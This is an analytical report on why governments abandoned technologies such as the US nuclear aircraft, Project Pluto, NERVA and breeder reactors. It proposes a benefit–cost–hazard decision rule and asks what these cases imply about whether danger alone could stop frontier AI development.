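# Why states abandon technologies: hazard, cost or lack of use

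## The question and the programmes compared

Governments have paid for many ambitious technologies and later abandoned them. The United States spent fifteen years trying to build an aircraft with a nuclear engine. Britain built large passenger airships to connect its empire, France and Japan built power reactors that would make their own fuel, and several states developed weapons from disease organisms. All of these could kill people, some of them in large numbers. It is less clear whether governments stopped because of the danger, since officials at the time often cited money, performance or the lack of any further use.

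From 1946 the US Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency then in charge of American nuclear technology, worked on a military aeroplane powered by a nuclear reactor. A reactor produces energy or useful radiation through a controlled, self-sustaining chain reaction of fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei (US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Reactor, nuclear*). President Kennedy ended the work in his *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* (1961). He wrote that about $1 billion had been spent and that a militarily useful aircraft was "still very remote". He expected to save $35 million in the next fiscal year and to avoid spending at least another $1 billion, the cost of reaching a first experimental flight. Time's report, *Grounded by the Budget*, described loud protests from the manufacturers. GAO, the audit office of Congress, later put the total spent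 at $1,040 million. The programme had produced engines that ran on nuclear heat on the ground and some shielding studies, but no prototype aeroplane.

Kennedy mentioned neither radiation nor crashes in his paragraph on the aircraft. That omission proves little by itself, because the paragraph is under a heading about savings in a budget message, where a president would talk about money whatever else he had in mind.

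The record of Project Pluto, an American missile programme of the same years, is more mixed. Pluto's engine was a nuclear ramjet, in which a reactor heated incoming air that then expanded out of the back and pushed the missile forward. The missile would have flown low, faster than sound and with unlimited range. According to a fact sheet from the Nevada National Security Site (2023), where the engine was tested, it would "deafen, flatten, and irradiate people along its flight path" before it dropped a bomb, and some in the military worried about what it would do to American allies. The same fact sheet notes that the Air Force was already deploying ballistic missiles that could carry out Pluto's missions. The AEC and the Air Force cancelled the project on 1 July 1964, after it had cost $260 million. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pluto* (1964) described a programme that had met or beaten nearly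 all its technical and budgetary goals and was "not a victim of failure". The magazine belongs to an association that supports the Air Force, so it was hardly neutral, but if its account was roughly right, neither engine failure nor overspending explains the cancellation. The remaining possible reasons are the danger and the availability of ballistic missiles, which the fact sheet does not rank.

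### What counts as abandonment

In this report, abandonment means a state's decision to stop developing or using a technology it had funded or promoted, with no plan to resume. The sponsor state is the government that paid for, owned or promoted the technology.

Several other decisions can look like abandonment, and Kennedy's message contains most of them. He deferred three squadrons of Minuteman missiles that would have been carried on railway cars, but development of the mobile missile continued. He sped up the withdrawal of some B-47 bombers, but the Air Force kept other bombers in service, so he was retiring an old model and keeping the technology. He cut the B-70, a bomber designed to fly at three times the speed of sound, to a few prototypes, saying he wanted to preserve the option of building it in numbers. He stopped the nuclear aircraft outright, both engine and airframe. A state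 can still keep much of what it learned from a machine it abandons, and Kennedy moved the research on high-temperature materials and high-performance reactors into the AEC's budget.

A pause does not count as abandonment, because the sponsor means to resume the work. Cancelling one part of a programme does not count either. In 1953, according to the historical account of the Air Force Materiel Command, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson abruptly cancelled the nuclear aircraft programme's experimental flights with a converted B-36 bomber. The programme itself continued until 1961.

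Lastly, a state may forbid private people to sell or use something it never sponsored. *The incandescent light bulb phase-out* (2021) examines one such case, the European Union's removal of incandescent bulbs from the market. Scholars who study how technologies end usually treat such bans together with cancelled state programmes. Peter Stegmaier uses "discontinuation" for any "rather actively pursued exit" from a technology and the industry, rules and habits around it, at any stage of its life. *Killing the coal*, a study of the exit from coal power, distinguishes this active phasing out from a passive fading out, in which use of a technology dwindles. Abandonment is narrower than discontinuation because it requires a sponsor that changed its mind. The narrower term suits the question better, since a government gives up much less by banning a product it never sponsored than by dropping its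 own.

### Hazard and the other reasons

Hazard is the harm that a technology may do to people, and its effect on the sponsoring state depends a good deal on who those people are. A state that loses its own crews or contaminates its own towns suffers directly, through deaths, compensation and lost votes. Danger to foreigners affects the sponsor less, unless they are allies whose goodwill it needs, like the people who lived under Pluto's likely routes. Some technologies, such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, could endanger everyone, including the sponsor's own population, but a state that gives one up alone gains little protection if its rivals carry on.

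AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list from a research group that studies the future of AI, draws a similar distinction. It reserves the label "resisted technological temptations" for cases in which people passed up a strong incentive because of harms that would not soon affect them, such as risks to distant people. The distinction is worth keeping because a government that grounds an aircraft for killing its own pilots acts in self-interest, and its decision is weak evidence of what governments will do to protect strangers.

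A sponsor abandons a programme because of cost when the programme requires more money than the sponsor will pay for the expected benefit. It abandons one because of technical failure when the technology does not work, or will not work within any period the sponsor cares about. In practice the two reasons overlap, since engineers can rescue many failing designs if they have enough money. Kennedy combined them when he told Congress to cut programmes in which "a very dim promise no longer justifies a very large cost".

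A programme has lost its mission when the task its sponsor wanted it for disappears. Often a substitute has arrived, another technology that gives the sponsor most of the same benefit. In other cases nobody performs the task any more. This seems to be true of the American nuclear rocket programme, Rover, whose engine project was called NERVA. A second fact sheet from the Nevada National Security Site (2023) traces its end to the decision to give up human exploration of Mars. But cost can be the reason a mission is lost. *Atomic energy*, an article on nuclear power in space, recounts that members of Congress turned against the larger version of NERVA because they saw it as the start of a Mars expedition that would cost $200 billion.

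Finally, a government may no longer want a machine because politics or security has changed, even though the machine and its price are the same as before. The change may come from an election, a treaty, better relations between rivals or a new threat.

Hazard can work through any of these. The money spent on containing a danger appears as cost, and voters' fear of it appears as politics. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, gives two causes for the decline of fast reactors in the United States, Britain and Germany. Worries about scarce uranium faded from the late 1970s, and the public grew hostile after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. The reactors were therefore losing their purpose in the same years that the hazard was turning the public against them, and the dates alone cannot separate the two causes. The reason to look for is the one without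 which the state would have continued.

### The programmes

A breeder reactor, the type in that last example, "produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes", according to the NRC's glossary entry *Breeder*. Ordinary reactors run mainly on uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. In a breeder, spare neutrons from the chain reaction convert the far more plentiful uranium-238 into plutonium-239, which can also serve as fuel.

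*Fast Breeder Reactor Programs* (Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues, 2010) explains why so many governments wanted breeder reactors. In the decades after the Second World War, planners expected nuclear power to grow so fast that cheap uranium would run short. They also assumed that breeders would soon compete on price with ordinary reactors, that they would be as safe and reliable, and that states could manage the risk of plutonium reaching weapons. According to the report, all four assumptions turned out to be wrong. One contributor, Gennadi Pshakin, rejected the overview's pessimism about the future of breeders, and India and Russia were still building them when the report was published.

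The hazards of a breeder affect more than one group. The demonstration plants used liquid sodium as a coolant because water slows neutrons down too much. Sodium has safety advantages, since it works at low pressure and tends to keep covering the hot core after a pipe breaks. But it also burns in air and reacts violently with water, which endangers workers and the plant. The plutonium endangers other countries because it can be used in bombs.

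The table lists the main programmes. For Superphénix, the years are those of operation, as Cochran and colleagues list them. The last column gives only the order of events, which does not establish why a programme was cancelled, even when the cancellation followed a crash or a successful test.

| Technology | State | Years | What it was for | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | United States | 1946–1961 | Military aeroplane with a reactor as its source of heat | President Kennedy cancelled it before a prototype existed |
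| Project Pluto | United States | 1957–1964 | Low-flying nuclear missile of unlimited range | The AEC and the Air Force cancelled it after successful ground tests |
| Rover and NERVA | United States | Mid-1950s–1973 | Nuclear rocket for travel between planets | The government ended it before any flight test |
| Clinch River breeder | United States | 1970s–1983 | Demonstration power plant | Congress stopped the money after site preparation had begun |
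| Superphénix breeder | France | 1985–1998 | Power plant of commercial size | The government closed it |
| Monju breeder | Japan | 1994–2016 | Prototype power plant | The government chose to decommission it after long shutdowns |
| Passenger airships | United Kingdom | 1924–1931 | Air routes across the British Empire | The government dropped the scheme after the airship R101 crashed in 1930 |
| Space Shuttle | United States | 1972–2011 | Reusable spacecraft for crews and cargo | NASA flew it for the last time in July 2011, after two fatal accidents |
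| Biological weapons | United States | 1943–1969 | Weapons from disease organisms and toxins | President Nixon renounced them |

Some of these programmes fit the definition of abandonment better than others. Monju ran for little more than a year before it stopped in 1995, but it was paused rather than abandoned until the decision of 2016. Cochran and colleagues still listed a possible restart in 2010. The Shuttle is a borderline case between abandonment and retirement, because the United States gave up the vehicle but not human spaceflight.

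The list also leans heavily towards the United States. American governments publish audits and budget messages that outsiders can search for motives, while much less is on record about cancelled programmes in closed states. Any pattern in the table may therefore partly reflect how the United States makes and records such decisions.

### Why the answer matters for AI

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, trained on very large amounts of data to do many kinds of task. Frontier AI covers these models and the training of their successors. Customers and governments want it, and private companies pay for most of it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, had the line "Winning the Race" on its cover. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes the plan as a strategy for building AI infrastructure quickly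 and achieving technological supremacy.

If states have stopped only technologies that were too expensive, broken or useless, then danger alone, however serious, may not be enough to stop one that works and is worth the money. The outlook would be better if some states had given up a working technology that they could still use because of the harm it might do. Such cases would be much stronger evidence that danger can stop a technology than the failure of any number of machines that nobody needed.

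Private funding is a further difference. Kennedy could end the nuclear aircraft by not paying for it, but a government that wanted to end frontier AI would have to forbid companies to spend their own money on it, which is closer to the ban on light bulbs than to cancelling a defence contract. The old programmes are therefore a better guide to why governments abandon technologies than to how a government would end frontier AI.

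Some writers are less gloomy about the history. *The discontinuation of socio-technical systems as a governance problem* (Stegmaier, Kuhlmann and Visser, 2014) opens by remarking that abandonment is more common than one would expect. Morrison (2025), in an essay for the magazine UnHerd, disputes the belief that nobody can put the AI genie back in its bottle. His first counter-example is the battery-powered taxis of London in 1897, which is weak here because they were a commercial venture, not a state programme. Matthijs Maas makes the argument more carefully in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). His subject is restraint, a decision to hold back indefinitely from developing, or at least deploying, a technology. This includes ideas that no state ever began to build as well as programmes that states dropped. He finds many examples and suspects that there are more, because people remember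 the weapons that appeared and forget those that stayed on paper. They also tend to assume that anything a state gave up could never have worked.

That second point is a good reason not to take every official explanation at face value. It does not show that the hidden reason was danger, and Maas does not claim that it always was. His examples include rivalry between officials, local taste and doubt about feasibility, and he accepts that the exact motives can be hard to establish. He also thinks restraint is less likely for AI than for many earlier technologies, partly because those offered no profitable uses during their development. His reading conflicts with the sceptical one over particular programmes. He lists the nuclear ramjet missile among the projects that the United States gave up over risks and treaty commitments, although by then the Air Force had ballistic missiles for the same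 targets. Kennedy wrote only of money and military use when he explained the end of the nuclear aircraft, but Maas gives two causes, "risk concerns and costs", and does not say whether either alone would have ended the programme.

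## How to tell which reason decided a cancellation

A programme can be dangerous, expensive and short of customers, so listing its faults does not show why its sponsor dropped it. Maas attributes the end of the nuclear aircraft to risk and cost, but both could have been real problems even if only one led to the cancellation. Identifying the deciding reason requires asking whether the state would still have cancelled the programme if one of the faults had been absent.

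### A decision rule

Suppose that a government continues a programme as long as

B − C − wH > 0

B is the future benefit the state expects from the programme, C is the cost the state still has to pay, H is the expected harm to people, and w is the weight the state gives that harm. B, C and H are sums of money, so estimating H means putting a price on deaths and injuries.

B is only what the programme adds over the next best option. If an existing missile can already reach the same targets, a new one is worth no more than its advantages over the old one. The risk of technical failure also lowers B. A machine that would be worth $10 billion if it worked, but has a one in five chance of working, has a B of $2 billion. If the programme's mission no longer exists, B is close to zero.

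H is the probability of an accident or other harm multiplied by its size. The weight w is 1 if the state counts a dollar of harm the same as a dollar of its own costs. It is usually lower when the victims are foreigners or not yet born. It can exceed 1, for instance when voters dread one kind of accident far more than others that kill as many people. All these quantities are what the government believed them to be at the time, because a danger that nobody in office knew about cannot have influenced the decision.

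Hazard decides a cancellation only if the benefit minus the cost (B − C) is positive and the weighted hazard (wH) is larger than that difference. If B − C is zero or negative, the state would have cancelled the technology even if it had been harmless.

### Three invented programmes

The figures below are in billions of dollars, and w is 0.75 throughout.

| Programme | B | C | B − C | H | wH | B − C − wH | Decision | Decision if it were harmless |
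|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 2 | 5 | −3 | 1 | 0.75 | −3.75 | Stop | Stop |
| Reactor | 10 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | Stop | Continue |
| Industrial technology | 500 | 100 | 400 | 40 | 30 | 370 | Continue | Continue |

The government would have cancelled the aircraft whatever its hazard, but it would have carried on if the remaining cost had been 1 instead of 5. Cost is therefore the deciding reason, even if newspapers campaigned against the aircraft and ministers sincerely worried about crashes.

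Suppose the aircraft is more dangerous, with H at 4. Then wH is 3, and the state would stop even a version that cost only 1. It would also stop a harmless version at the original price. Hazard and cost are each sufficient to end the programme and neither is necessary, so neither is the deciding reason. Some real programmes probably ended this way.

In the reactor's case, a fairly small hazard outweighs a thin margin. Hazard and cost both decided the cancellation, because the state would have kept the reactor if it had been harmless or had cost 1 less. The result also depends on who is in danger. If most of the likely victims live across a border and w falls to 0.25, wH is only 0.5 and the state keeps the same reactor.

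The industrial technology is the most dangerous of the three in absolute terms and the safest from cancellation. H would have to exceed 533, more than thirteen times the figure in the table, before the government stopped. Suppose that all the harm would come from one catastrophe costing 5,000. An H of 40 then means that the government puts the chance of the catastrophe at 0.8 per cent. If L is the size of the loss, the chance p at which the government would stop is

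p > (B − C) / wL

which comes to 400 / 3,750, or about 11 per cent. With w at 0.25 the threshold rises to 32 per cent. With w at 0.05 the weighted loss is only 250, less than the margin of 400, and the government would continue even if it were certain of the disaster. Only a huge hazard could stop such a technology, and the government would have to believe in it beforehand.

### Danger that appears as cost

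A hazard affects cost and benefit as well as harm, although the rule treats the three as separate. Builders pay for shielding and thicker walls, and interest mounts up while regulators process licences. Frightened customers may refuse to buy the product.

Suppose a power plant has a B of 8 and a C of 10, and its designers have made it so safe that wH is only 0.1. Officials who cancel it will report that it was too expensive, and they will be right. But suppose also that 3 of the 10 pays for containment, licensing and delay that a harmless plant would not need, and that public fear has cut B from 9 to 8. A harmless plant would have had a B of 9 and a C of 7, and the state would have built it. The hazard therefore decided the cancellation, almost entirely by raising C and lowering B. A fair test removes every effect of the hazard, including these.

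Ordinary nuclear power may be a real example. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by Jeffrey Heninger, reports that American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Heninger blames increasingly strict safety rules from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator, especially rules that changed during construction. Construction costs also rose in most other countries, though by very different amounts. South Korea was the exception, and its costs are about a quarter of the American ones. Given that gap, the high American price is probably not inherent to reactors, but the gap alone doesn't show how much of the difference comes from safety rules rather than, say, wages or better management.

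Danger can also raise costs after a long delay. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which draws lessons from Heninger's studies, points out that manufacturers normally learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition led companies to build fewer reactors, so they learned more slowly. If that is right, fears from the 1970s can keep prices high decades later, and documents can record those prices without ever mentioning danger. Breeder reactors raise the same difficulty.

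This reasoning is easy to misuse. Every aircraft, bridge and power station carries some safety costs, so an author who subtracts them freely can blame hazard for almost any expensive failure. To support the claim, someone has to show roughly what the safety measures cost and that the programme would have been worth the money without them.

### Money already spent

C covers only future spending. When Kennedy cancelled the nuclear aircraft, the money already spent could not be recovered, so C was only the cost of continuing to a first flight. If a state has spent 9 on a programme that needs another 2 and will yield 1.5, finishing it loses another 0.5. If the same programme would yield 3, the state should finish it, however far over budget it is. Past overspending matters only because it suggests that the estimate of the remaining cost may be too low.

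Governments often keep putting money into a failing project because of what they have already spent on it, a habit psychologists call "escalation of commitment". Stopping means admitting that the earlier money was wasted, and the people who have to admit it are often the ones who approved the spending.

Political scientists who study termination, the deliberate ending of public programmes and agencies, describe a related reluctance. DeLeon (1977), in *A theory of termination in the policy process*, thought scholars had neglected the subject because termination is emotionally unpleasant and politically difficult. He proposed giving agencies an incentive to evaluate their programmes and close the bad ones. In *Afterward*, deLeon (1997) still found termination hard, particularly when unlikely allies joined forces out of self-interest to save a programme.

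One can add this resistance to the rule as a political loss from stopping. Suppose the government would lose 4 by cancelling the invented aircraft, through angry contractors, lost jobs and embarrassment. It would lose only 3.75 by continuing, so the programme survives although it is worth less than it costs. A crash then raises wH from 0.75 to 1.25 and the loss from continuing to 4.25, so the government stops. An election that brought in ministers with no stake in the aircraft, and so cut the political loss to 3.5, would also have ended the programme. The crash was therefore a trigger that set the date of the cancellation, though newspapers will naturally report it as the cause. The underlying reason was that the aircraft was not worth its price.

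A programme's survival is poor evidence that it was worth the money. Similarly, when a state cancels a programme shortly after an accident, the timing is poor evidence that danger was the reason.

The reasons officials give may also mislead, because agencies have their own interests. Hill, Glennan and Bodilly (1986), in *Obstacles to the Termination of Air Force Activities*, reviewed why firms and government agencies find it hard to end major activities. They suggested that the Air Force might decide to start terminations itself as the best way to keep control over its missions. A service that thinks this way may propose ending a sound programme to protect one it prefers.

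DeLeon (1982), in *Policy Evaluation and Program Termination*, gave three rationales for ending programmes: saving money, inefficiency and political ideology. He thought ideology the most important. He did not list danger, which counts slightly against the view that hazard often decides cancellations, but he was writing about public programmes in general, and most of those involve little physical hazard.

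### Evidence about what would have happened

The best evidence of why a government cancelled a programme is a paper in which officials considered a safer or cheaper version and recorded whether they would have kept it. This can help show whether the decision would have been different without the danger or the cost. More generally, internal papers are usually better evidence than public statements. A minister who announces a cancellation is speaking to voters, contractors and allies, and will prefer the reason that offends them least. Memoranda from before the decision are less guarded, although an official who wants a programme cancelled will still pick the argument most likely to persuade a superior.

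Without such papers, even a well-documented history can leave the motive unclear. Heninger could not tell why the NRC's rules grew so strict. The commission may have had no incentive to see new plants built, or opponents of nuclear power may have deliberately used regulation to slow it down. To decide between these explanations, AI Impacts would have had to find out what individual commissioners wanted in the 1960s and 1970s.

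Timing helps identify the deciding reason when only one reason has changed. Germany in 2011 comes close to a natural experiment. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had earlier decided to phase out nuclear power slowly, and Angela Merkel's government had reversed that decision. Then an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan, protests broke out, and the same government resolved to close every German reactor by 2022. The accident did not make German reactors more expensive to run or their electricity less useful, so the likely reason was fear of the hazard and the politics of that fear. Conditions in Germany already favored an exit, since the country had an old anti-nuclear movement and nobody there had started building a new reactor since 1982.

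Dates help much less when several things happen together, as they did with American attempts to make rain by seeding clouds. Maastricht University's *Pulling the plug on a technology*, an article about Zahar Koretsky's research, puts American spending in 1974 at around $100 million a year, adjusted for inflation. The public liked the idea until it learned that the technology had been used in the Vietnam War, and the outcry forced the government to withdraw most of the money. Maas, in his Verfassungsblog essay, credits treaties with ending the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. The two accounts may concern different programmes, one civilian and one military, or the outcry may have helped to bring about the treaties. Koretsky also found, in early results, that small-scale seeding against drought continued with little change. Some users evidently still thought it worth paying for,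 so it cannot have been plainly useless.

A reason that was absent cannot have decided a cancellation. Project Pluto's good test results, for example, are evidence that technical failure did not end it. Maas's examples include programmes that posed little physical danger. A Soviet committee stopped OGAS, an early computer network, and conflicts of interest among the state elite ended France's hovertrains. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended a ten-year effort to build thinking machines and moved the money to more practical computing. Governments evidently drop ambitious projects that pose little danger, so even when a cancelled programme was dangerous, the danger may not have been the reason.

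Decisions can also be compared across states. France gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power and the United States about 20 per cent, while Italy closed all its plants by 1990 after a referendum that followed Chernobyl. Reactors work on the same physics in all three, so the hazard alone cannot explain such different choices. France had no oil of its own and adopted its nuclear plan after the oil crisis of 1973, so its B was unusually high. The government adopted the plan without public or parliamentary debate, which gave opponents little chance to raise w. This comparison is weak, however, because the countries are poorly matched.

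What replaced an abandoned technology can also help show why the state abandoned it. According to *The Dynamics of Policy Change*, an article in Policy Sciences, most terminations lead to a successor policy. Hazard was probably the deciding reason if the state accepted a more expensive or less useful replacement to escape a particular danger, but probably not if the replacement is about as dangerous and does the job better or more cheaply. Germany made up part of its lost nuclear power by burning coal, which cost more and polluted the air. This strengthens the case that fear of radiation decided its exit.

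### Two surveys of restraint

Maas has compiled the largest collection of possible cases. In online comments about the project, he put the number at about 160 and described the list as preliminary, with many entries needing much more analysis. The list includes his ratings, which he calls subjective, of how strong the restraint was and how well each case carries over to AI. It is a place to look for evidence, but it does not establish that danger was the deciding reason in every case.

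Maas mentions that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered, and that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which spread "death dust" instead of exploding. In his summary of motives, some sponsors thought that a technology would not work, would cost too much or would duplicate another. Others stopped because of political instability, infighting or diplomatic bargaining. He writes in the Verfassungsblog essay that only "in a few cases" did restraint seem to reflect genuine concern about risks, treaties, international standing or public pressure, so even those few cases may not all have been decided by hazard.

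Maas warns against hindsight, which could make some cases of real restraint look like cases where the technology was unviable. Other cases of restraint may have left no public record, in which case his count is too low.

AI Impacts instead studied three cases in depth: nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials. All three come from its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for temptations that people resisted because of harm to others. In such cases, the rule's B − C should be large and the actor's own share of H should be small. AI Impacts also estimated how much value the actors gave up, which most writers on restraint do not attempt.

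For American nuclear power, Heninger started from a price of $150 per megawatt-hour, of which construction makes up 80 per cent. At South Korean building costs, which are a quarter of the American ones, the price would fall to $60. He then assumed that nuclear electricity could be $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal and that it replaced coal for a fifth of American electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year. This would directly save $16 billion a year, and cleaner air would prevent about 20,000 early deaths annually. If the reactors replaced natural gas instead, the direct saving would be marginal and cleaner air would prevent about 2,000 deaths a year. Gas took much of coal's share of the American market between 2010 and 2022, so the United States may now be giving up much less than $16 billion a year.

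The German figures allow a rough estimate of w. Economists cited by AI Impacts estimate that closing half the country's reactors added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and brought benefits worth $0.2 billion a year by reducing nuclear waste and accident risk. For the hazard to outweigh the operating costs alone, the government must have given it a weight w above 8 or believed it was far greater than the economists did. The operating costs exclude $1.8 billion a year in climate damage and 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution.

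A second study with the same main title, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), covers geoengineering by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Heninger puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the benefit to the world at $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Yet no state has tried it, and since 2010 opponents have helped to stop both outdoor experiments that scientists proposed. Governments say they know too little about the risks, and they lack that knowledge partly because the research has not been done.

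Most of the benefit, however, would go to people outside the country that paid. Heninger estimates the net gain for a single large country, the most likely candidate, at about $10 billion a year, between a hundredth and a thousandth of the global figure. Oil companies would gain little, and coastal cities could build dykes for the same money or less. A danger too small to outweigh trillions of dollars in benefits might easily outweigh $10 billion, especially since the country would also face its neighbours' anger if the rains shifted.

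The third case concerns vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately expose them to the disease. This gives an answer much faster than waiting for them to catch it. AI Impacts (2023) estimated that such trials could have brought forward the COVID-19 vaccines by two months, or by six under a much more speculative plan that skipped most of the preparation. The pandemic cost the United States $10–22 trillion over 25 months, so two months come to $0.8–1.8 trillion. Pfizer or Moderna could have expected additional profits only in the billions. The boards that approve medical research had even less to gain, since the public blames them for harmful trials and rarely credits them for useful ones. For a review board, B is close to zero and w is high, so it will refuse many trials that would benefit society as a whole. The rule's weakness here is that it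 treats the state as a single decision-maker, although one cautious office can sometimes stop what the rest of the government wants.

In all three cases, it is unclear who could have captured the value, so AI Impacts's summary of the studies leaves open whether the temptation was nearer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases demonstrate strong resistance to temptation. The problem is least serious for Germany, which bore the cost of closing its own reactors. The other two cases are also poor examples of abandonment in the strict sense, because no state had built a geoengineering programme to give up, and researchers have run dozens of challenge trials for other diseases.

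### Unviable technologies and missing cases

Sceptics say many of the technologies on Maas's list were abandoned because they were no good. Batteries that held too little energy are a more obvious explanation for the decline of the early electric car than the one Maas gives. He attributes it to taste, because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never carried out, but it is hard to think of a target that would have needed such a bomb. If B was near zero in such cases, they are not evidence of how governments respond to danger.

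The objection is right about much of the list, but it can be overapplied. A technology that nobody develops stays crude, and its crudeness can later be mistaken for the reason nobody developed it. We can avoid this mistake by asking what the decision-makers believed at the time. If they expected the technology to work and stopped it because of the harm, hazard decided the cancellation, even if engineers later found a fatal flaw. Hazard was not the deciding reason if they thought the technology would never work, even if they were wrong.

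A collection of cancelled programmes also cannot show whether danger makes cancellation more likely, however carefully its author studies each case, because it leaves out the programmes that survived. Suppose governments cancel 30 of 100 dangerous programmes and 30 of 100 harmless ones. An author who collects only the cancelled dangerous programmes will find 30 apparent examples of danger leading to cancellation, although danger made no difference to the rate. If governments had instead cancelled 45 of the dangerous programmes, danger might account for the additional 15.

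The bias can also run the other way and hide the effect of danger. Ideas that officials rejected as too dangerous before spending anything never appear among cancelled programmes. If governments start dangerous projects only when they expect a great deal from them, the dangerous programmes on record will be unusually valuable. They may then survive as often as harmless programmes even though danger counted heavily against each of them. A state's decision to keep a dangerous technology is therefore useful evidence only alongside an estimate of what the state would have lost by giving it up.

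## Programmes that lost their mission: nuclear aircraft, missiles and rockets

The nuclear aircraft, Project Pluto and the nuclear rocket all put a reactor into a flying machine, and the danger was obvious without an accident to demonstrate it. In 1948 a group of scientists called the Lexington Project assessed the prospects of nuclear flight for the AEC. *Dreams of Nuclear Flight*, a student paper on the programme (Stoffel, 2000), reports that the group thought a manned aircraft would be easier to build than a nuclear ramjet or rocket, but still expected it to take about fifteen years and well over a billion dollars.

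### Two engines for one aircraft

An ordinary jet engine compresses air, heats it by burning fuel, and lets it expand through a turbine and out of the back. A nuclear jet heats the air with a reactor instead, so a small load of uranium could keep an aircraft up for days. The Air Force badly wanted that endurance in 1946 because early jets burned fuel very quickly and refuelling in flight was still complicated, as Gasser (2023) recalls in *A Brief Case History of the Air Force Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program*. Gasser was an Air Force officer on the project and had little patience with its critics.

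General Electric (GE) worked on a direct cycle, in which air from the compressor passed through the reactor, where the fuel heated it, and then into the turbine. Pratt & Whitney worked on an indirect cycle, which kept the air out of the reactor. Liquid metal carried heat from the core to a heat exchanger, and a second loop of liquid metal carried it to radiators inside the jet engine.

GE chose the direct cycle because it promised a fairly simple and dependable engine, according to its final report, *Comprehensive Technical Report General Electric Direct-Air-Cycle Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* (Thornton and Rothstein, 1962). On 31 January 1956 GE ran an aircraft engine on nuclear power for the first time. But air carries heat poorly, so the reactor had to be large, which in turn required a large shield. The air also flowed past the fuel before leaving the engine as exhaust. In one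 experiment engineers deliberately starved two fuel elements of air, and Stoffel reports that some of the damaged fuel escaped with the exhaust.

Cooling the reactor with liquid metal allowed a smaller core and a lighter shield, but Pratt & Whitney was well behind. According to the GAO, the AEC noted in November 1959 that nobody had used the chosen coolant in a reactor and that the company had never built or run a reactor. The AEC would not choose between the two engines, and the government kept paying for both.

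### Was the shield a safety problem or a performance problem?

A working reactor gives off neutrons and gamma rays that would soon injure a crew sitting a few metres away. Designers divided the shield, putting part of it around the reactor and part around the cabin. This saved weight but let more radiation out in other directions, where it made metals brittle and lubricants gummy. According to *Details on the NX2*, a magazine article from the period about Convair's planned aircraft, every cubic foot of cabin needed 50 to 500 pounds of shielding.

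Convair tested crew shielding by flying a converted B-36 bomber with a small reactor on board, which did not power the aircraft. Smithsonian Magazine's *The World Wasn't Ready for Nuclear-Powered Bombers* (2025) reports that the bomber flew for 215 hours, with the reactor running for 89 of them.

The shield was heavy because it had to protect people from the reactor, and its weight reduced the speed and payload the Air Force could get from the aircraft. Andrew Kalitinsky, the head of Convair's nuclear department, said in the magazine article that a shield could stop even the smallest leak, but only by making the aircraft much heavier for the same thrust. A submarine's reactor is just as dangerous to the people near it, but a submarine can carry a heavy shield without much trouble, so the hazard was a much smaller problem for the Navy.

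A fair test of whether hazard ended the nuclear aircraft has to imagine it without the shield as well as without the radiation. That aircraft would have been lighter and faster, and it might well have lasted longer. In December 1956 the Air Force cancelled its first planned nuclear bomber, the WS-125A, which was supposed to cruise for 40 hours and then sprint at two and a half times the speed of sound. The Air Force and the AEC told GE that the engine's forecast performance did not justify a weapon, a decision that a lighter aircraft might have changed.

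Removing the shield seems unlikely to have changed the decision of 1961, because it would have answered only the Pentagon's complaint that the shield made the aircraft too big and slow. TIME's *Slow Bird*, written when the programme was twelve years old, reports that complaint and several others. The engine's only advantage was endurance, which aerial refuelling had largely matched, and planners expected missiles to make both jets and nuclear aircraft obsolete. The engine would also have been so hot that heat-seeking missiles could hardly miss it.

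### The risk of a crash

Officials worried about crashes well before any nuclear-powered aircraft had been built. Safety staff at the AEC's testing station in Idaho found that test aircraft crashed mostly on take-off or landing, so an accident was likely to happen close to the base (Idaho National Laboratory, 2024). In 1957 they set fire to a used fuel element from another reactor to see what a burning wreck might release. After two hours at 2,250°F the element was still essentially intact. They then heated fuel in an induction furnace, and it melted within ninety seconds (Idaho National Laboratory, 2024).

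In December 1957 a Pentagon-appointed committee recommended that, during peacetime testing, no aircraft fly over the continental United States with its reactor in a state where a crash could release much radioactive material. It wanted a base on the coast or an island. The Air Force had argued that limited flights from Idaho, under strict controls, would not put the public at undue risk. The AEC disagreed, and in December 1958 its commissioners voted unanimously not to allow test flights from Idaho or any other AEC site. The Air Force had by then spent about $780,000 on studies and designs for the Idaho base. The AEC's general manager later told GAO that the potential risks had more than outweighed this spending.

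Here a hazard outweighed money and convenience, which makes this the best evidence in the file that danger mattered. But the vote only limited the hazard, and the programme continued for more than two years afterwards. In February 1960 the Pentagon's director of research was still planning a flight in the middle of the decade and expected studies of reactor hazards to help him choose a base.

A reactor accident did not stop the work either. On 18 November 1958, a month before the commissioners voted, a false power reading caused too many control rods to be withdrawn from GE's third test reactor, and several rings of fuel melted. GE repaired the reactor and later used it to run two jet engines for 126 hours.

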